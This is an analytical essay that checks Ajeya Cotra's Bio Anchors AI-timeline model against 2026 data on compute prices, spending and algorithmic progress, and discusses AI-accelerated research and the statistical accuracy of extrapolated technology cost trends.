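Cotra's main source was Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. A summary of an older study of six areas of computing suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra chose slower rates than these for three reasons. Image recognition has a clear benchmark that many researchers can work on directly. Nobody had yet trained a transformative model, so any savings would have to come from research on other tasks. And such a model might need separate advances in vision, language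 and movement before the total compute needed to train it halved.

The limits on total savings rest on another argument, that if the compute requirement was already low in 2020, better algorithms had less waste left to remove.

These were sensible reasons for caution, but there was also reason to expect faster progress, because Hernandez and Brown's method largely misses improvements that depend on scale, and even the lowest anchor is more than ten billion times as large as AlexNet's training run.

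Cotra wrote that the adjustment left "massive room for judgment" and that algorithms were the part of the model she had studied least. In her post *Draft report on AI timelines*, she also warned that many inputs were still uncertain. Readers could change any of them in a spreadsheet.

### The forecast for 2026 and what happened

Cotra's detailed forecasts begin in 2025. The table extends her spending and price trends by one year and applies her halving times for algorithms from 2020 onwards.

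| Term | Forecast for 2026 | What happened | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 5.3 × 10^17 | About 1.9 × 10^18 | 4 times too low |
| Cost of the largest run | $1.4 billion | At least $260 million | Up to 5 times too high |
| Compute of the largest run | 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.5 times too high |
| Saving from algorithms since 2020 | 3× to 8× | About 730× | 90 to 220 times too low |
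| Effective compute | 2.5 to 6 × 10^27 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^29 FLOP | 60 to 150 times too low |

The largest known run is Grok 4, from 2025. The forecast for that year was 4 × 10^26 FLOP, only 20% too low. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so someone may have completed a larger run since.

The actual price is a rough estimate that assumes an H100 costs $30,000, uses $3,000 of electricity over five years and runs at 40% utilisation. It leaves out networks, buildings and staff, so Grok 4 probably cost more than $260 million. Even so, the forecast seems to have been right about compute partly because Cotra overestimated both the price of computing and how much developers would spend, and the two errors cancelled out.

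The price error came mostly from the starting point. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) quotes three corrections that Cotra listed in 2022. Her 2020 estimate was based on Nvidia's V100, but the A100, which came out just after the report, gave two to three times as much computing per dollar. Large companies paid between a third and a half of the rental price she had used. Utilisation had also risen from about a third to about a half. Together these corrections give 6 to 14 times as much computing per dollar, and her revised figure for 2025 was 9.5 times the old one. The assumed rate of improvement caused much less of the error. Doubling every 2.5 years means 32% a year, and Epoch AI has measured 49% a year since 2023.

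The algorithms row assumes that the compute needed falls threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three similar estimates, with halving times of six to eight months, but these depend heavily on how researchers separate the effect of algorithms from the effects of scale and data. At the 1.57-fold a year that Patel and Han measured in small models, algorithms would have cut the compute needed only about 15-fold by 2026, and the forecast would have been too low by a factor of two to five. So the forecast was fairly clearly too low, but it is uncertain by how much.

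### How many years each error adds

The medium-horizon anchor has the largest weight. A simplified calculation using only that anchor starts from 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and caps spending at 1% of US GDP, which was $233 billion in 2021 and grows 3% a year. With Cotra's other assumptions, the necessary training run becomes affordable in 2043. Her full model gives a later median, 2052, because it also includes much higher compute requirements.

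| Assumptions changed | Year the run becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| None | 2043 |
| Algorithms improve 3× a year, up to the 1,000× limit | 2043 |
| Algorithms improve 3× a year, without a limit | 2032 |
| Spending grows 3.5× a year and FLOP per dollar 1.49× | 2039 |
| Faster spending, prices and algorithms, without a limit | 2030 |

Correcting the assumptions about algorithms makes the most difference, bringing the date forward by 11 years, compared with four for spending and prices. Cotra's limit on algorithmic progress was as important as the rate, because a faster rate alone does not change the date. The original forecast already reaches the 1,000-fold limit by 2040, before the run becomes affordable in the 2040s. At threefold a year, algorithms reach the limit in 2026 and then stop improving.

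Removing the limit is also a strong assumption. The 2032 date requires algorithms to improve threefold a year for 12 years, a total improvement of more than 500,000-fold. If part of the measured progress comes from one-off gains, such as better-filtered web pages and Chinchilla scaling, that pace may not last 12 years.

### Revisions and retrospectives

Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2050. A reader asked whether she still expected algorithmic efficiency to double every 2.5 years, when newer data suggested it doubled every year. She later gave a median of 2031 or 2032 for a weaker milestone than transformative AI. The 2020 model had given about a 10% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by then.

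Other forecasters made the opposite mistakes. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with strong forecasting records, known as superforecasters, predicted some of the same quantities. Hadshar compared their median answers with Cotra's:

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Later doubling time of spending | 2–2.5 years | 8.4 years |
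| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Halving time of the compute needed | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Putting the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model moves the median to about 2090. Their forecasts were closer on algorithms, although the question covered only image recognition. Their spending forecasts were much too low, and by 2023 a training run had already cost more than they expected for 2024. Many had multiplied current costs by a modest factor, and one team noted that costs seemed stuck at around $10 million. Cotra instead asked how much companies could afford to spend if AI looked valuable enough, and this predicted spending better than the recent trend did.

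Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026) concludes that the model's structure was sound but that its median forecast was about 20 years too late because it underestimated algorithmic progress. It cites a 2025 analysis by John Crox, who checked Tom Davidson's later version of the model against Epoch AI's data. Crox found that effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, with physical compute growing 3.6-fold and efficiency threefold. With these figures, Davidson's model gives a median of 2030.

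Astral Codex Ten compares the 10.7-fold growth with a forecast of 3.6-fold a year, which coincidentally equals the measured growth in physical compute. If the forecast included 30% a year from algorithms, as the article says, the remaining 2.8-fold came from physical compute. Algorithms then account for about three-quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. The yearly average doesn't show how well Cotra forecast the first five years, when she expected compute to grow quickly before spending slowed.

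According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's estimate was low because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, and progress is faster on harder ones. That can be only part of the explanation, because Erdil and Besiroglu found fast progress even at AlexNet's accuracy. Cotra's choice of source mattered more than her adjustment to it. Hernandez and Brown's rate is equivalent to efficiency gains of 68% a year, so using it unchanged would have closed just under a third of the gap between 30% and 200%.

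Some critics saw the weakness early. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that the algorithm forecast relied on one paper about image recognition. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expected faster progress and objected that the model used single values for halving times, which made its results look too certain. The model gave only an 8% chance that the necessary compute would be affordable before 2030. A range of rates for algorithms, with no fixed limit, would have given earlier dates a higher probability, even if nobody knew the right rate.

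None of this shows that 2030 is correct. Astral Codex Ten judges the old median mainly against what forecasters now expect. The corrected model agrees with those expectations, but it has not yet passed a test against actual events.

### How much compute the target needs

The requirement is a separate source of error. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that her distribution for it covers more than 20 orders of magnitude. For the neural-network anchors, Cotra used this formula:

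training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses to process as much data as a person does in one second, about 10^16 FLOP. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14, and K × P^α is the number of training examples the model needs. H, the effective horizon, is the length of one example, measured in seconds of human experience. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost immediately, but one learning to run a company might need years of experience for each lesson. Training compute is proportional to H, so a horizon of one year requires about 30 million times as much as a horizon of one second. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

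Cotra's horizon is how much experience a model needs for each lesson during training, while METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Astral Codex Ten uses METR's horizons to argue that the shortest of Cotra's horizons is already ruled out, because AI systems can do most tasks that take people seconds and still aren't generally intelligent. But a model trained mostly to predict the next word can complete tasks that take people hours, so evidence about one horizon doesn't settle the other.

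Effective compute gives a more direct test. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, the largest known training run is equivalent to 3.6 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is 36 times the lifetime anchor's central estimate, so the absence of transformative AI counts against that anchor. The short-horizon anchor, at 10^31 FLOP, is about 30 times larger than the run and remains untested. If algorithms have improved only 1.57-fold a year, the run falls slightly short of even the lifetime anchor. Recent AI progress can therefore help narrow down the compute requirement only once the dispute over the rate of algorithmic progress is settled.

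The number of training examples is also uncertain. Cotra assumed that it grows with P^0.8, but the 2022 Chinchilla result makes it proportional to P, so a brain-sized model would need much more data. However, a commenter on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* argues that the same result may allow a much smaller model to match human performance, which would reduce the requirement.

### When AI speeds up its own development

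Cotra's model assumes that better algorithms halve the compute needed for training at a fixed interval. Davidson's 2023 version lets AI contribute to research, so progress speeds up as AI improves. According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of AI development, expresses the effect as an "AI R&D progress multiplier". This is the speed of algorithmic progress with AI help divided by its speed with human researchers alone. If efficiency normally triples each year, a multiplier of 2 gives two years' progress in one, a ninefold gain.

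The multiplier can rise as algorithms improve. Suppose it starts at 1 and doubles with every 100-fold gain in efficiency. If efficiency grows at a constant threefold a year, each tenfold gain takes 25 months. With the rising multiplier, the first takes 21 months, the second 15 and the third 11. Taken literally, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about six years. But if further improvements also become twice as hard to find with every 100-fold gain, the two effects cancel and efficiency keeps growing threefold a year. The forecast therefore depends on whether AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty of research.

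The AI Futures Model, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in December 2025, includes this feedback and replaces the biological anchors with measurements of AI systems. It uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an "Automated Coder" requires. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In its mid-2026 update, the group moved its expected dates slightly earlier.

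The change makes these models more realistic but harder to check. A forecaster can compare a constant halving time with several years of data, but can't tell much about how a multiplier will behave later if it has barely risen so far.

A shortage of compute could limit the acceleration. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that a University of Chicago team found the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. A laboratory with a million automated researchers would still have to wait for its experiments to run. In a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Phil Trammell writes that the researchers' ability to divide work and combine the results could also limit progress.

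### Evidence of acceleration in 2026

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. AI was writing most of the company's production code, but an internal index of its models' capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

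About 88% of code changes at the company still needed a person to steer or contribute. If every change took equal effort and the other 12% took no human time, engineers would finish the same work only 1.14 times as fast. AI presumably also saved time on the 88%, but writing code is just one part of research, so even a large saving there might not speed up research much overall.

A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind gave a different impression. In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026), he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. His statement and the October finding could both be true if AI help is making up for research that is getting harder, or if most of the gains came after the period the October report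 covers. The October finding is better evidence about the rate of progress because it rests on an index tracked over time.

Research output is rising at OpenAI. Epoch AI studied contributors to Codex, the company's coding tool, and measured the share of working days on which they added code that would normally take very high effort. That share rose from about 2% to 8% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. This is a clear sign that AI helps engineers produce more, but it need not mean that progress in algorithms also quadrupled.

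*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models completed tasks of up to 27 hours half the time, and usually matched or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. These results make a higher multiplier more plausible in the near future, but they don't measure it. Time horizons also grow when developers use more compute, and even if a model can do a researcher's task, limited chips may still delay the experiments needed to test its ideas.

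## How accurate extrapolated technology trends have been

A single forecast, such as Bio Anchors, can be right or wrong by luck. To learn how reliable trends are in general, researchers have made thousands of hindcasts for older technologies, from transistors to beer. Costs mostly kept falling at roughly their past rate. Errors grew with the length of the forecast, regularly enough that a short formula gives their typical size. AI trends meet only some of the formula's conditions.

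### Forecasting from time or from production

In its general form, Moore's law is the claim that a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, is the claim that the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Moore's law, Wright's law and four others on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. Each technology had 10 to 39 years of cost and production data. For every possible starting year, they fitted each law to the earlier data and forecast the later costs. They measured error as the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs, so a forecast of three times the actual cost counts the same as a forecast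 of a third of it.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was almost as accurate. A law based only on each year's production did worse over short periods. A law that combined time with total production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

The square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 0.025 a year. In the same study, the forecast cost of solar electricity in 2020, based on data ending in 2009, was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, with a typical error of a factor of two either way. For 2030, the forecast was 2 cents, with a typical error of a factor of about five.

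The two laws performed alike because production usually grows exponentially. If total production grows as e^(gt) and cost falls as e^(−at), where t is time in years, then cost is proportional to total production raised to the power −a/g, which is Wright's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports that g was 0.318 and a was 0.121 for solar modules, so total production doubled every 2.2 years and cost fell 23% with each doubling. Forecasting a 23% fall per doubling therefore gives the same result as forecasting a 23% fall every 2.2 years, as long as production keeps growing at that pace.

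Year-to-year swings in production also don't make the forecasts of Wright's law and Moore's law differ much, because a running total smooths them out. Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies and found that Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law, even though they gave it the true later production figures, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

When production speeds up or slows down, Wright's law predicts that progress will change pace too, while Moore's law predicts that it won't. METR's estimate of the hours of work behind each 1% gain in the NanoGPT speedrun is similar to Wright's law, since it ties progress to effort rather than to the date. AI chips offer a rough test of the two laws. Sales of computing power grew faster in 2023 than afterwards, so Wright's law would suggest faster gains in performance per dollar that year, but most of the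 gain came later, with the switch to Blackwell chips. A single change of chip generation is weak evidence against Wright's law, but it shows that neither law works well over periods as short as a product cycle.

### A formula for the error

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how wrong a forecaster should expect to be. They modelled the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

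y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + n

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of K. K is the yearly scatter, meaning how much progress varies from one year to the next. The forecast starts from the latest cost and adds μ for every year ahead. Its error has a variance of:

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes in the record. The first term comes from future shocks, which add up year after year. The second comes from estimating μ from m noisy changes. That estimate has a variance of K²/m, and its error is multiplied by τ over τ years, so it adds τ²K²/m to the variance of the forecast error.

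The model's estimate of μ depends only on the first and last points of the record, because the values in between cancel out. The model also treats every shock as permanent, so an unusual final point shifts the whole forecast. Starting an AI forecast from AlphaGo Zero in 2017, instead of from OpenAI's trend line, would make every later value about 50 times higher. Still, Farmer and Lafond found that starting from the latest value gives better forecasts on average than extending a fitted line, especially over short periods.

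The formula was tested with 6,391 hindcasts (forecasts of years already past) for 53 technologies. Each hindcast used six years of data and looked up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as expected from the formula, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected.

Farmer and Lafond explained the difference by autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. In their corrected model, 63% of each year's shock carries over into the next year. This nearly doubles the variance of long forecasts, and the corrected formula matched the errors at almost every horizon. But they chose the 63% to produce that match. The average they measured in the individual technologies was about 25%, which makes the predicted errors too small. Fitting one number to 20 horizons at once is still a reasonable test of how errors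 grow, but weaker evidence about their size.

Forecasts improved with longer records, up to 16 yearly changes, the most that Farmer and Lafond could test properly. This suggests that old data remained useful. At horizons beyond 11 years, there was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast.

### A training run forecast two, five and ten years ahead

The formula works for any quantity that changes by a roughly constant factor, including training time. Suppose that the compute needed for a given model has fallen threefold a year for ten years, with a yearly scatter of 0.5. The yearly fall would then be between 1.8-fold and 4.9-fold in about two-thirds of years. Suppose also that a training run takes 90 days today and that the hardware stays the same.

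For a forecast five years ahead, τ + τ²/m is 5 + 25/10 = 7.5. Its square root is 2.74, and multiplying by 0.5 gives a standard deviation of 1.37. An 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations, or 1.75, either way, and e^1.75 is about 5.8. The true training time should therefore be within a factor of 5.8 of the forecast four times out of five.

| Years ahead | Forecast | 80% range, ten-year record | 80% range, three-year record |
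|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 days | 3.7 to 27 days | 3.1 to 32 days |
| 5 | 8.9 hours | 1.5 to 51 hours | 0.9 to 92 hours |
| 10 | 2.2 minutes | 7.5 seconds to 39 minutes | 2 seconds to 2.5 hours |

The three-year record makes little difference to a forecast two years ahead, when most of the uncertainty comes from future shocks. Ten years ahead, error in the estimated trend accounts for about three-quarters of the variance, and the forecast range is far wider.

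Even these ranges are too narrow. Farmer and Lafond's correction for autocorrelation widens the ten-year range in the third column to between 3 seconds and 99 minutes. The table also assumes that the forecaster knows the yearly scatter, but a forecaster with a three-year record has to estimate it from three numbers, which may be close together by chance. Allowing for this widens the five-year range in the last column to between 17 minutes and 12 days, before any correction for autocorrelation. The GPT-3 extrapolation of 2023 used a single change between two rounds, which is not enough to estimate scatter at all.

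A scatter of 0.5 is also fairly optimistic. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster were more erratic. Their two fitted curves, when extended to a threefold yearly improvement, give a scatter of 0.54 or 0.86. With 0.86, the five-year forecast could easily be wrong by a factor of 20 instead of 5.8.

### Do AI trends fit the model?

Most data series on AI progress are short. Nagy and colleagues accepted only technologies with at least ten years of data, no missing years and a unit that served the same function throughout. None of MLPerf's tasks is old enough to qualify, and Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet series is also too short.

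Measurement errors also distort estimated growth rates more when the record is short. If training compute actually grew threefold a year, but the estimate at one end of a three-year record was off by a factor of three, the estimated rate would be 2.1-fold or 4.3-fold a year, depending on the direction of the error. Over ten years, the same error would give 2.7-fold or 3.3-fold.

Studies of algorithmic progress in language models have longer records, but they don't measure how much progress varies from year to year. Ho and colleagues, for example, gave an interval only for the average rate. A forecaster who extends both ends of that interval includes the uncertainty about the past trend but leaves out future shocks. In the five-year example with a ten-year record, those shocks account for two-thirds of the variance.

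Changing benchmarks cause another problem. Farmer and Lafond wanted units that mean the same thing every year, such as a kilowatt-hour of electricity, and cited television sets as an unsuitable technology because their quality had improved so much. Language models are more like television sets, because the same test score means less once developers train for the test. Combining several benchmarks into one longer series can add errors that the formula doesn't account for.

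The past errors were measured on a favourable selection of technologies. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and removed 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and corn. They judged improvement on the whole record, which a forecaster at the start would not have had. In their data, the cost of nuclear electricity rose by about 14% a year, and for decades experts forecast American nuclear costs at about a third of their actual level. Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong bias in their own dataset, which comes mostly from published studies of falling costs. AI forecasters select in a similar way, because people usually start measuring a trend after it has become impressive.

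A random walk also cannot represent a limit that has not yet affected the data, such as the power limit that stopped processor clock rates from rising. Some of the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied did change trend suddenly, and the measured errors reflect those changes. But the errors are averages over many technologies, so they are not a reliable guide for a particular technology with a known limit.

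OpenAI's 2018 trend in training compute shows how much a forecast's expected error depends on the assumed scatter. The trend was based on about five years of data, and extending it eight years from AlphaGo Zero gave a figure about 100,000 times too high. With a yearly scatter of 0.5, the formula makes this a miss of five standard deviations, which should almost never happen. For a trend that fast, Farmer and Lafond's two curves give scatters of about 1 and nearly 2. Even with a scatter of 1, the miss is only about two standard deviations after correcting for autocorrelation. Neither curve is reliable here, because none of the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied improved nearly that fast. Still, applying this method in 2018 would have shown that an eight-year forecast was almost worthless.

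### Fast trends and predictable trends

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026), Roodman and Bye measured the lowest cost of running a model that reaches a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. This cost has fallen 13-fold a year, which they describe as four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing fell, six times as fast as computing, 18 times as fast as lithium batteries and 54 times as fast as electricity. These ratios only make sense on a logarithmic scale, where they mean that the cost of DNA sequencing fell about 1.9-fold a year and the cost of computing about 1.5-fold.

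The comparison ranks technologies by how fast they improve, not how predictable they are. The next table applies the formula to five technologies from Farmer and Lafond's data, assuming a ten-year record and a forecast five years ahead, without correcting for autocorrelation. The last column divides the error by the yearly trend to express it in years.

| Technology | Yearly scatter | Forecast fall in cost | 80% range, either way | Same error in years |
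|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-density polyethylene | 0.06 | 1.6× | 1.2× | 2.1 |
| Solar modules | 0.15 | 1.6× | 1.7× | 5.3 |
| DRAM memory | 0.38 | 9.5× | 3.8× | 3.0 |
| Transistors | 0.24 | 12× | 2.3× | 1.7 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.83 | 67× | 18× | 3.5 |

Polyethylene and solar modules got cheaper at the same rate, but solar prices were much more erratic, and their range includes a small rise in cost. DNA sequencing got cheaper the fastest of the five, and the size of its fall in cost was by far the hardest to forecast. Forecasting a fall was still safe, because even the slow end of the range is a 3.6-fold fall. The error in years was also ordinary, because a fast trend makes up a large shortfall quickly. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that a fast-improving technology will become much cheaper, and of roughly when it will reach a given price, while having little idea of its price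 on a particular date.

The same probably applies to AI. If a three-year record shows AI prices falling 13-fold a year, extrapolating it five years ahead gives a 370,000-fold fall. The 80% range runs from 3,400-fold to 40 million-fold if the yearly change in the natural log of price has a standard deviation of about 1, the lower of the two values that Farmer and Lafond's curves give for a trend this steep.

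Roodman and Bye also found direct evidence that the rate is not constant. The cost of reaching a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up. If the logarithmic rate declines steadily between those two values, the cost falls about 350-fold in the first two years. Extrapolating the initial rate would give a 5,600-fold fall, which is 16 times too large. The random-walk formula does not account for this slowdown because it is based on a constant average rate.

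The rate also depends on the test. Roodman and Bye found falls of 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. According to 爱范儿's *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Epoch AI itself cautions that developers may have trained some models for the benchmarks and that three years of data are not enough to estimate every trend reliably.

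These are also prices for using a model, so they depend on profit margins and on how much investors subsidise customers. A price war could make them fall faster without shortening any training run.
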